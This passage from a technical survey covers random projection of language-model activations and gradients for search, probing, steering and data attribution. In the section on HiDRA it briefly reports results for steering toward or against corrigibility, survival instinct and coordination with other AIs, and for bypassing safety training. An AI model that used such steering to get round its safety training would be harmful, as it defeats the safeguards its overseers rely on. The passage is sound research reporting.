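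A random sketch makes this worse. Even if every u_i is perpendicular to the mean, so that m·u_i is exactly 0, the sketch estimates that term with an error of 10 × 1/√512, or about 0.44. The error in v·u_i is only 0.044. The ranking noise is therefore about 0.44 without centering and 0.044 with it, while the true similarities lie between −1 and 1. (The total error of each uncentered inner product is about 6.3, but most of that comes from m·m and is the same for the whole store.)

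For example, suppose the individual parts of two stored activations have cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with the query's individual part and are otherwise unrelated. The sketch puts the two activations in the wrong order about a third of the time without centering, and less than once in 100,000 draws with it. To get the same accuracy without centering, k would have to be a hundred times larger, or 51,200, which is far more than the original 3,584 coordinates.

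The large error comes from the mean in the query. Centering only the query would turn the nuisance term into v·m, which is the same for every stored activation. An analyst who forgot to subtract the mean before sketching can also subtract its sketch afterwards, because a linear sketch satisfies Px − Pm = P(x − m).

An analyst has to subtract the mean before any quantization that can't be undone, such as reducing the sketch to signs. With the mean included, two activations whose individual parts are unrelated have a cosine of 0.990 and differ in about 23 of 512 bits. Two whose individual parts have a cosine of 0.8 differ in about 10 bits, but tens of thousands of the 26 million unrelated activations would also differ from the query in 10 bits or fewer by chance. After centering, the expected differences are 256 and 105 bits, and chance matches practically disappear.

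HARP removes the top ten principal components only from queries, which is enough for exact inner products but not for sketched ones. A stored activation's components in those directions vary from token to token, and sketching turns them into ranking noise. If they make up half of the activation's squared length, removing them before sketching lowers the error from 0.044 to 0.031. The store could keep those ten coordinates separately at full precision, using another 20 bytes per activation.

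### Measurements on stored activations

Most published tests on real activations are of learned compression or quantization. Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of random projection in *Beyond the Final Embedding*. They stored every token's final-layer activations from text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for search, and used them to find the parts of long conversations that answer a question. The table shows the percentage of relevant passages among the first ten results on one benchmark, LoCoMo, with index sizes for a representative set of 568 passages.

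| Storage | 1,024 dimensions | 2,560 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per number | 68.5% (154 MiB) | 67.9% (377 MiB) |
| 4 bits per number | 68.4% (26 MiB) | 68.5% (57 MiB) |
| Random projection to 128 dimensions, 4 bits | 66.7% (11 MiB) | 63.1% (15 MiB) |

Reducing the precision to 4 bits barely lowered recall. Adding random projection lowered it by 1.7 points for the smaller model and 5.4 for the larger one. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, the drop was about 1.6 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger, although the smaller model lost 9 points on a set of corporate sustainability reports. Replacing approximate search with exact search changed recall by less than 2 points in the four settings that Luo and colleagues tested.

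These losses may not carry over to HARP. Luo and colleagues combine the token matches with a separate similarity score for the whole passage, which can hide some of the loss, and they search hundreds of passages, whereas HARP searches 26 million activations. But they scale the activations to length 1 and don't mention centering them, so some of the loss may come from a shared mean. They tested only k = 128, where the error for unrelated pairs is twice as large as at k = 512. *Clark Hash* (2026) also combines random projection with quantization, storing a sentence embedding of 384 numbers in 48 bytes, but sentence embeddings are less similar to the token activations HARP searches than Luo and colleagues' activations are.

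Learned directions are a serious alternative to random ones for compressing activations, because principal component analysis on 3,584 coordinates is easy. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) was an early test, using models that look up stored activations to help predict the next token. It reported that keeping the top 256 or 512 of 1,024 principal components predicted text as well as the full vectors or better and ran three to four times faster, but that predictions became much worse below 256 dimensions. *DReSD* (2025) uses the same kind of compression to search a language model's activations for likely continuations. *Knowledge Base Index Compression via Dimensionality and Precision Reduction* (2022) found that centering and rescaling text embeddings after compression consistently improved retrieval. But unlike a random sketch, principal components fitted to general text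 may discard directions that matter for new material, such as HARP's legal documents.

Nearest-neighbor search can also improve a model's average predictions while working poorly for rare tokens. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) used product quantization to store about 117 million 1,600-dimensional activations from GPT-2 XL. Looking up neighbors improved the model's overall perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68 on text chosen to contain many rare words. For rare tokens, however, the predictions from neighbors were worse than the model's own, and most searches did not retrieve the correct token.

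Nishida and colleagues found that rare tokens had larger quantization errors, but compression was only part of the problem, because the activations of rare tokens were also more spread out and mixed with those of other tokens. An analyst searching for an unusual behavior should check recall on rare examples separately. A random projection at least doesn't favor common activations, because its expected error does not depend on how often similar vectors occur in the store.

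## Probing and steering in randomly projected activation spaces

A sketch has to meet a stricter requirement for linear probes than for nearest-neighbor search, which only has to rank stored activations by similarity. A linear probe is a classifier that detects a concept in an activation x by comparing the score w·x with a threshold. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common ways to compute the direction w from labeled examples. One takes the difference between the two classes' average activations, which HARP's agent also uses. The other takes the first principal component of the activation differences between matched pairs.

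Steering adds a multiple of the same kind of direction to the model's activations while it runs, so that the output shows more or less of the concept.

### Preserved distances and weaker probes

Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the concept shifts the average activation by 4. Activations with and without the concept are then 4 standard deviations apart along the best probe direction. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is Φ(4/√2) = 0.998, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

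If we now project onto a random 512-dimensional subspace and multiply by √8 to preserve lengths on average, the class averages are still about 4 apart. But the noise also keeps its total squared length of about 4,096, now spread over only 512 directions, so its variance in each direction rises from 1 to 8. The separation therefore falls to 4/√8 = 1.41 standard deviations. The AUC drops to 0.84, and the accuracy of the best threshold on balanced classes from 98% to 76%.

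The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma still holds here. The average squared distance between two activations is 8,192 within a class and 8,208 across classes, a difference of 0.2%. The sketch distorts squared distances by about 6%, which is a small error by the lemma's standards but far too large to preserve the difference between classes.

When noise is equal in all directions, projection multiplies the separation by √(k/d), the same factor that brought related and unrelated TRAK scores closer together. Reaching an AUC of 0.99 would require k of about 2,770, which saves only a third of the storage. Even with only 100 labeled examples per class, a probe built from the difference of averages does better on the full activations, with an AUC of about 0.87, than on the sketches, where it is about 0.66.

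Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, measured a similar shrinkage in ten language models with 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters. When Bell projected middle-layer activations onto k = 128 directions without rescaling, the typical distance between nearest neighbors shrank to a fraction of its original value that closely followed √(k/d) (slope 0.93, R² 0.93). For a model with width d = 5,120, the rule gives 16%. The directions were those to which the next-token loss is most sensitive, not random ones, and Bell measured distances between prompts rather than the accuracy of probes.

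A probe's failure on sketched activations does not show that the model lacks the concept. Before drawing that conclusion, an analyst should train the same probe on full activations for at least a sample of the data.

### Noise in a few directions

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make the loss far smaller. In the extreme case, if all the variation and the concept itself lie within 100 directions, a random projection to 512 dimensions keeps those directions distinct, and the best probe loses nothing.

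Between these extremes, the random-matrix result that treats a sketch as an extra ridge gives an estimate. If the noise has variance v_j in direction j and the concept shifts the average by δ_j, the squared separation after projection is about

Σ δ_j²/(v_j + μ), where μ solves Σ v_j/(v_j + μ) = k.

The sketch thus acts as if it added noise of variance μ to every direction. For example, if 100 directions have variance 1, 500 have variance 0.02 and 3,496 have variance 0.01, then μ is 0.095 at k = 512. A concept that shifts a direction of variance 1 by 4 starts with a separation of 4 and keeps 3.82. A concept that shifts a direction of variance 0.01 by 0.4 also starts with a separation of 4, but it falls to 1.24 because the added noise variance is more than nine times the direction's original variance.

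Those figures are for a probe that has learned to down-weight the loud directions. A plain difference of averages gives a separation of only about 0.8 for the quiet concept, an AUC of 0.71. The choice of probe can matter more after projection than before it.

### Rare concepts: PCA or a random projection?

PCA would keep the 512 directions with the most variance. In the example, these are the 100 loud ones and 412 of the middling ones, so the quiet concept disappears entirely:

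| Stored numbers | Separation, loud concept | Separation, quiet concept |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 coordinates | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Random projection to 512 | 3.82 | 1.24 |
| Top 512 principal components | 4.00 | 0 |
| Top 100 components, rest projected to 412 | 4.00 | 1.22 |

PCA keeps the concept if it is common and deletes it if it is rare. If half of the tokens have the concept, the shift of 0.4 adds 0.04 to the variance of its direction, for a total of 0.05, and PCA keeps that direction. If one token in a thousand has it, the shift adds only 0.00016. In this example, PCA keeps the direction when more than about 7% of tokens have the concept. A random projection weakens the concept by the same amount however rare it is.

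The table's last row follows the design of Li, Zhang and Fang (2026), in *PRAC*. They compress activations during training, when a program must hold them in memory until it computes the gradients. Their method stores the largest components exactly and projects only the remainder at random, because projecting the largest components at random would add a lot of noise. They prove that this gives the smallest variance of any unbiased projection of that size, under an assumption about how the components decrease in size. The method cut total training memory by up to 36% with almost no loss in performance. It also suits an analyst who doesn't yet know which concepts will matter, although they did not design it for probes.

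It is unclear how often real concepts lie in low-variance directions. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) studied 27 word-level concepts, such as verb forms, in 17 language models. They ranked directions by the variance of each model's output matrix. The top directions, which accounted for 93% of that variance, contained on average only half of a concept direction's squared length, compared with 76% for random directions. They warn that PCA can miss such concepts. However, they measured variance in the output matrix, not in the activations that an analyst would compress, and in 4 of the 17 models the concepts lay no further into the low-variance directions than matched random vectors did.

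The share of activation variance that lies along a learned direction varies widely. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction separating true from false statements accounted for between 0.5% and 29% of the variance, depending on the task. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports 1.6% to 4.8% for another learned direction, compared with 0.05% to 0.26% for random directions. PCA would probably keep directions like these.

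Several probing studies also lost little by using PCA. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the best accuracy for each target varied by no more than 5 percentage points as the number of components ranged from 4 to 64. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinations from 512 principal components of activations that have 2,048 to 5,120 coordinates. Keeping all the coordinates and tuning the probe's regularization worked marginally better, so either approach was adequate. These results suggest that PCA loses little for concepts that are common in the data used to fit it, but the studies didn't test rare concepts, such as one that appears once in a thousand tokens of general text.

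### Published tests of random projection

Few published studies test probes on randomly projected activations. The closest test is in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). A concept bottleneck model reduces an activation to a set of scores, each meant to represent a human concept, and then classifies from those scores alone. Replacing the learned concept directions with random ones lowered accuracy only slightly when the number of scores stayed the same. As the number of scores grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier on the full activations. A random projection can therefore preserve the information needed for an ordinary classification task, but the experiment did not cover weak or rare concepts.

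*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) used linear fits to predict brain responses from the features of image models. Randomly projecting the features to 30,000 dimensions left the scores of four models nearly unchanged. The study varied the projection size for only one model, which needed 30,000 to 50,000 dimensions to match the unprojected features, far more than the few hundred that would let activations be stored in little space.

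Other studies use much smaller projections. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) projects activations to 64 dimensions to compare the geometry of a model's layers. Its ranking of the layers stayed stable with larger projections and with the full activations, though ranking a few dozen layers by averages over many tokens is much easier than classifying single tokens. *LOCKR* (2026) trains an error detector on activations projected to 128 dimensions with random signs, partly so that the detector's input is the same size for models of different widths.

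No published work seems to have tested a sparse autoencoder trained on randomly projected activations. Interference between its features is a reason for caution. If 50 features of equal strength are active at once in random directions, reading one by an inner product picks up interference from the other 49, typically about 11% of the feature's strength in 4,096 dimensions and 31% in 512. Training the autoencoder can correct some of this interference, but weakly active features would be harder to recover.

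Steering from a sketch is harder than probing because it needs a direction in the full activation space. Mapping a 512-dimensional direction back through the transpose of the projection gives a vector whose cosine with the original direction is only about 0.35. Using this vector to shift an activation by the intended amount along the original direction would also shift it 2.6 times as far perpendicular to that direction. As with HARP's store, rerunning the model on a few source texts to recover their full activations avoids this problem.

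A projection inside the model can also weaken steering. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, inserted random projections into a model's attention layers and fine-tuned it. This made the model more resistant to steering that bypasses safety training. However, the model then failed on many prompts unlike its fine-tuning data, so part of this resistance may come from a general loss of information.

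### HiDRA: lifting activations before steering

In June 2026, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, used a random matrix for the opposite purpose, to make activations longer. Their method, HiDRA, multiplies an activation x of d coordinates by a Gaussian matrix A with m rows, where m is larger than d. It then applies a nonlinear function σ to each coordinate, adds a steering vector v with strength α, and reverses the first two steps:

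x_new = A⁺ σ⁻¹(σ(Ax) + αv)

Here A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which recovers x exactly from Ax. The vector v is the difference between the average lifted activations of examples with and without the target behavior. HiDRA doesn't train any parameters.

Without σ, the lifting would have no effect. The vector v would be Aδ, where δ is the ordinary difference of averages, and the formula would reduce to x + αδ, which is standard steering.

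The default σ is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope s between 0 and 1. After it is applied, classes that differ only in spread can have different averages. Suppose a coordinate is equally often −1 and 1 in one class, and equally often −3 and 3 in the other. Both averages are 0, so the difference of averages can't distinguish the classes. Applying the leaky ReLU with s = 0.5 changes the averages to 0.25 and 0.75.

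Pham and colleagues prove a lower bound on this extra signal, assuming Gaussian features. The bound is positive only if the classes' variances differ enough relative to the difference in their means, so it guarantees no extra signal when the means differ strongly, which is when ordinary steering tends to work.

The truthfulness experiments use TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. The baseline is Mean-AcT, an earlier method based on differences of averages.

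| Model | Steered tokens | No steering | Mean-AcT | HiDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | all | 38.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | prompt only | 38.5 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | all | 34.9 | 37.1 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | prompt only | 34.9 | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The evaluation used only about 40 questions, so HiDRA's lead over Mean-AcT amounts to a few answers. Each method's score is also its best across eleven steering strengths. On Gemma, the share of truthful answers fell from 70% without steering to 62.5% or 67.5% with HiDRA, so the higher score came from more informative answers.

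The second test used Gemma-2-9B-IT and multiple-choice questions about six behaviors, with 50 test questions for each. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behavior when steering against and toward that behavior. CAA (contrastive activation addition) is ordinary steering with a difference of averages, and SAS steers in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder.

| Behavior | No steering | Against: CAA | Against: SAS | Against: HiDRA | Toward: CAA | Toward: SAS | Toward: HiDRA |
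|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Corrigibility | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Short-term reward | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Survival instinct | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

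HiDRA had the strongest effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but several margins were small. In a third test, it was somewhat better than Mean-AcT at bypassing safety training in most settings. Steering one layer with m = 8,192 took no more time than CAA. Steering every layer took 18% more time than Mean-AcT.

In the multiple-choice comparison, HiDRA may steer more strongly than ordinary steering does with the same α. To undo the leaky ReLU, HiDRA divides shifts of negative coordinates by the slope s. If coordinates change sign freely between examples and the shifts are small, its average push along δ is (1 + s)²/(4s) times that of ordinary steering. That factor is only 1.03 at s = 0.7, the slope in the truthfulness test, but about 3 at s = 0.1, the slope apparently used for the multiple-choice results. In a separate test that steered every layer, slopes of 0.1 to 0.3 produced garbled text. A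 measure based on the probability of a single answer letter would not detect this damage.

The effect of m also fits poorly with the theory, which describes the limit of very large m. For hallucination, at m = 8,192, steering against the behavior gave a probability of 0.00 and steering toward it gave 0.42. At m = 131,072, the values were 0.24 and 0.35, close to CAA's 0.24 and 0.30. If differences in spread explained the gains, a larger m should capture those differences better.

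Another possible explanation is random scatter from the step that maps activations back. Irregular shifts of size τ in the lifted coordinates leave a perturbation with a squared length of roughly τ²d/(m − d) after the pseudoinverse. With d = 3,584, this is 7τ² at m = 4,096, 0.8τ² at m = 8,192 and 0.03τ² at m = 131,072. At m = 4,096, steering toward hallucination lowered its probability to 0.05, which suggests the intervention disrupted the model. Comparing HiDRA with ordinary steering at the same perturbation length, with and without added random noise, would help separate these explanations.

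## Testing compressed attribution against models retrained without the data

An analyst can check a sketched activation against the full vector it replaces. Attribution scores are harder to check because even an uncompressed score can point to the wrong text. Only retraining shows what a model would have learned without that text. In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues removed the sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, trained a second model on the rest, and tested whether compressed influence scores from the original model pointed to the removed sentences.

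### Removing a pattern and retraining

The models are versions of GPT-2 trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. Sindlinger and colleagues tested them on four grammatical patterns, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence, such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The attribution test uses only the pairs that the full model passed and the retrained model failed, because removing the sentences from the training data plausibly caused those failures.

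For facts, they used both this corpus and 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They removed every sentence that names both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that name only that entity. To pass, a model had to rank the right answer first in three different phrasings.

Removing sentences reduced accuracy on grammar more than on facts. For the largest model, accuracy on reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself") fell from 75% to 50%, which is chance level. Accuracy on facts with at least ten supporting sentences fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%, and on Wikipedia from 20.5% to 17.3%.

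Such small drops make the facts an unreliable test. On Wikipedia, the full model alone answered correctly on 261 facts, but the retrained model alone did so on another 158. Some of these reversals come from the multiple-choice format, because a model trained without text about Warsaw is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models were also trained on their data in different orders. If random differences caused most of the 158 reversals, they probably also caused a similar number of the 261 differences, which would then not depend on the removed sentences. The "there" pattern is much more consistent, with 69 pairs in the expected direction and one in the other.

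### How often the scores found the removed sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues scored about 5 million sentences for each test. They multiplied the gradient of each weight matrix on both sides by random sign matrices, reducing it to 64 × 64 numbers. The larger architecture has 96 such weight matrices, so each sentence's sketch has about 393,000 numbers, a 768-fold compression. They scaled each sketch to length 1 after any curvature correction.

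Their three methods differ in the curvature matrix they use. Gradient similarity uses none. TrackStar estimates curvature from the sketches of both training sentences and queries (in this version, without the optimizer correction). K-FAC fits its two small matrices to the full-size layer and multiplies their inverse square roots into the projection matrices, so one step corrects and compresses the gradient. With K-FAC, the sketch only has to preserve inner products of gradients that have already been corrected. TrackStar instead inverts a sketched curvature matrix, which is the harder case in Hu and colleagues' theory.

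They ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence of a pair minus their influence on the incorrect one. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the table shows the share of the top ten results that contained the pattern.

| Pattern | Pairs | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
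| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, TrackStar did best, with 35% on the openly licensed corpus and 26% on Wikipedia, and K-FAC was close behind.

TrackStar's poor result on questions may come from mixing queries into its curvature matrix, which suppresses whatever the queries have in common. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the queries shared an irrelevant template, but here they share the grammatical pattern that the search is supposed to find. This can't be the whole explanation, because TrackStar did well on the "there" pattern.

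The labels for the question pattern are also unreliable. In a manual check of 100 sentences, the filter found 62% of the true examples, and 62% of the sentences it flagged were true examples. A search that returned only true examples might therefore score about 62%, which makes K-FAC's 50% look better.

The reflexive result depends on which pairs are included. "Himself" is two tokens in this model's vocabulary and the other reflexives are one, which biases a comparison of total probabilities. When Sindlinger and colleagues used the average probability per token to decide which pairs a model passed, 222 pairs remained and K-FAC's precision rose to 46%.

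### Keyword search as a baseline

BM25, the keyword search that earlier studies used as a baseline, reached 100% on reflexives. The test's design nearly guarantees this score, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive. Contrasting them amounts to searching for the word "himself", and the researchers had found the target sentences by searching for the same words.

BM25 was about as good as K-FAC on questions but worse on the other patterns and on facts. Some pairs for "anymore" and similar words differ only in a word such as "not", which is common in sentences without the pattern. For facts, the contrast between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" leaves only "France" to search for, so a sentence about French wine scores about as well as one about Paris. BM25's low score on facts with the contrast is partly a result of the test design, since it did much better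 when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone.

The influence methods, by contrast, needed the incorrect sentence for reflexives and for words such as "anymore". K-FAC's precision on both fell substantially when it ranked by the correct sentence alone. An analyst usually has no matching wrong version of a real output, so these searches would probably work less well in practice than they do in the table.

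### What the scores found instead

Many of the other top results for grammar were related to the pattern. For example, a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" shares some structure with the query "The boy hurt himself". The correct results were often close lexical matches. At 5.6 billion tokens, 96% of K-FAC's correct results for reflexives contained the same reflexive as the query, and 88.5% of those for the "there" pattern contained the same quantifier.

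For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. A few stated the same relation for a different entity, such as Germany's capital for a question about France's.

About 22% had no finite verb, and most of these named a correct entity, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these results to scaling every gradient to length 1. To see how this can happen, suppose the tokens in a sentence contribute mutually perpendicular gradients of length 1, and only tokens naming a relevant entity match the query, each with an inner product of c. The total gradient of a sentence with T tokens then has length √T.

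| Sentence | Score before scaling | Score after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, one entity | c | c/√4 = 0.5c |
| 25 tokens, both entities | 2c | 2c/√25 = 0.4c |

Before scaling, the sentence that names both entities scores twice as high as the fragment, but after scaling the fragment scores higher. Scaling helped Chang and colleagues by keeping out long, irrelevant passages, but when the search is over single sentences, it can favor text too short to contain a statement. Setting a minimum text length, or dividing by less than the full gradient length, might avoid both problems. Sindlinger and colleagues did not run their methods without scaling, so the size of the effect is unknown.

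### Are results without the pattern mistakes?

A result that lacks the pattern can still have taught the model something. In the fact experiment, a correct result has to name both entities, so sentences that name only one count as misses, even though some of them were among the sentences removed before retraining.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and computed EK-FAC influence scores without random projection. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not contain the construction and retrained from the same starting weights.

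Accuracy on held-out pairs fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop appeared for every phenomenon in all five models tested and ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest, again excluding those with the construction, lowered accuracy less. For the five phenomena with enough examples, even removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction lowered accuracy less.

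Precision measured as in Sindlinger and colleagues can therefore count important training sentences as errors. It also gives keyword search credit for finding text that contains a word, even if the model learned little from that text.

The largest drops were generally on phenomena the models had barely learned, such as one on which the full model scored 31%. Some of these drops may reflect weak preferences about the test's sentence templates rather than grammar. Dai and colleagues removed 60,000 sentences at a time, so their result supports the list as a whole but not any individual sentence near the top.

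### How much of the error comes from the sketch?

Sindlinger and colleagues used the same 64 × 64 projection in all their main experiments, so those results do not show whether a larger sketch would have found more of the removed sentences. They also ran a small comparison, on 16 pairs per pattern and 500,000 candidate sentences, with an almost uncompressed method. This method kept the training gradients at full size and replaced each curvature-corrected query gradient with a rank-32 approximation.

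Among sentences containing the pattern, the almost uncompressed method's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the sketched K-FAC and EK-FAC scores, depending on the pattern and the version. The sketched versions' scores correlated with one another at 0.90 or above. The almost uncompressed method never had the best top-ten precision, but it was at most 6 percentage points behind the best version.

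The rank-32 step probably explains little of the disagreement. A ten-token test sentence gives each layer a gradient of rank ten at most, because each token adds one outer product. The ridge in the curvature correction can raise the rank, but the extra components are likely to be small. The random projection therefore probably causes most of the disagreement, although a difference in how the versions scale gradients could also contribute.

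If so, the sketch changed which sentences ranked highest without much changing how many of them had the pattern. Top-ten precision can't detect such a change because it counts any sentence with the pattern as correct. An analyst asking what kind of text taught the model to use reflexives could tolerate the change, but someone trying to identify the particular documents responsible could not.

In another small comparison, the details of K-FAC made little difference. Correcting the full gradient before projecting it gave an average precision over the four patterns of 56.1% with EK-FAC and 55.9% with K-FAC. Folding the correction into the projection matrices, as in the main experiments, gave 54.1%. Gradient similarity averaged only 40% in the main results, so having a curvature correction mattered much more than its exact form. The exception was TrackStar, which also averaged 40% despite its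 correction.

Dai and colleagues provide a second, looser comparison. Their ranking also scales gradients after curvature correction. Among the top 100 sentences, 90% contained the "there" construction but only 1.4% contained the reflexive one. These numbers are not comparable with the table above, because their filter accepts a reflexive only if the subject contains a relative clause, which is true of 0.01% of the corpus. The "there" pattern was also easy to find without random projection, so its high score is probably due more to the pattern than to the sketch.

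### The same method with and without projection

The clearest test of projection comes from the dattri-LLM library. Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC with full gradients and with a 64 × 64 projection of each layer. They compared both with retraining, removing one of 512 short texts at a time, in the same setup they used for random masks. The table gives each version's rank correlation with the actual changes in loss, with the time to score 64 queries in parentheses.

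| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

Projection made little difference on the two smaller models, and with only 50 removed texts, the small gain on GPT-2 may be chance. On OLMo, projection reduced the correlation by a quarter but was 27 times faster. The same 64 × 64 sketch compresses a square attention matrix 144-fold in GPT-2, 576-fold in Qwen and 4,096-fold in OLMo. Wider layers may also have too many important directions for 64 rows on each side to keep separate. The projected version estimates curvature after projection, so the drop in correlation includes the effect of any resulting error in the inverse curvature.

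The models Sindlinger and colleagues trained have a width of 768 or 1,024, within the range where projection did little harm here, which suggests that projection wasn't their main problem. But they searched millions of sentences instead of 512 texts, and a larger, more varied collection can have a larger effective dimension and so need a larger sketch.

Liu and colleagues tried only this projection size, so the test does not show whether a larger sketch would close the gap on OLMo.

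### Errors that remain without compression

Full gradients still leave most of the error on some tasks. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, the library that Sindlinger and colleagues used, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and computed LDS from 400 retrained models and 50 queries:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC, no gradient compression | 0.257 |
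| TrackStar, 1,024 numbers per weight matrix | 0.184 |

MAGIC works backwards through every training step to calculate how the query's loss depends on each example's weight. SOURCE approximates this calculation from a few checkpoints, and the other two methods use only the finished model.

MAGIC's near-perfect score shows that adding up the effects of single examples can predict the effect of removing many of them, at least in this short fine-tuning run. EK-FAC's much lower score therefore comes mainly from its formula and its approximate curvature. TrackStar scores 0.073 lower than EK-FAC, and Quirke and colleagues consider this consistent with TrackStar's compression. But TrackStar also uses a different curvature matrix and scales gradients to length 1, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

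MAGIC takes too much time and memory for most searches. In the dattri-LLM tests, it took 1,265 seconds on GPT-2, compared with 15 for projected EK-FAC, and it ran out of GPU memory on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It also requires control of the training run. Quirke and colleagues did use it on a 7-billion-parameter model by training only LoRA adapters. After they retrained without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC scored highest for biosecurity knowledge, the loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

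Part of the formula's error comes from ignoring the optimizer. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that follow an example's effect through the later training steps. These methods usually assume plain gradient descent, even when the model was trained with AdamW. Modeling AdamW correctly raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.480 to 0.842 on GPT-2, and from 0.330 to 0.665 on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Both gains are larger than any loss from projection in the dattri-LLM comparison.

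The corrected formula still assumes that removing an example has a small, linear effect at every step. Deng and colleagues found that the resulting error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps that follow. On a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.786 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.205 at 0.001. Training a model from scratch on billions of tokens takes far more steps than the 16 updates in the dattri-LLM test, which gives this error more time to build up. A larger sketch would not reduce it.
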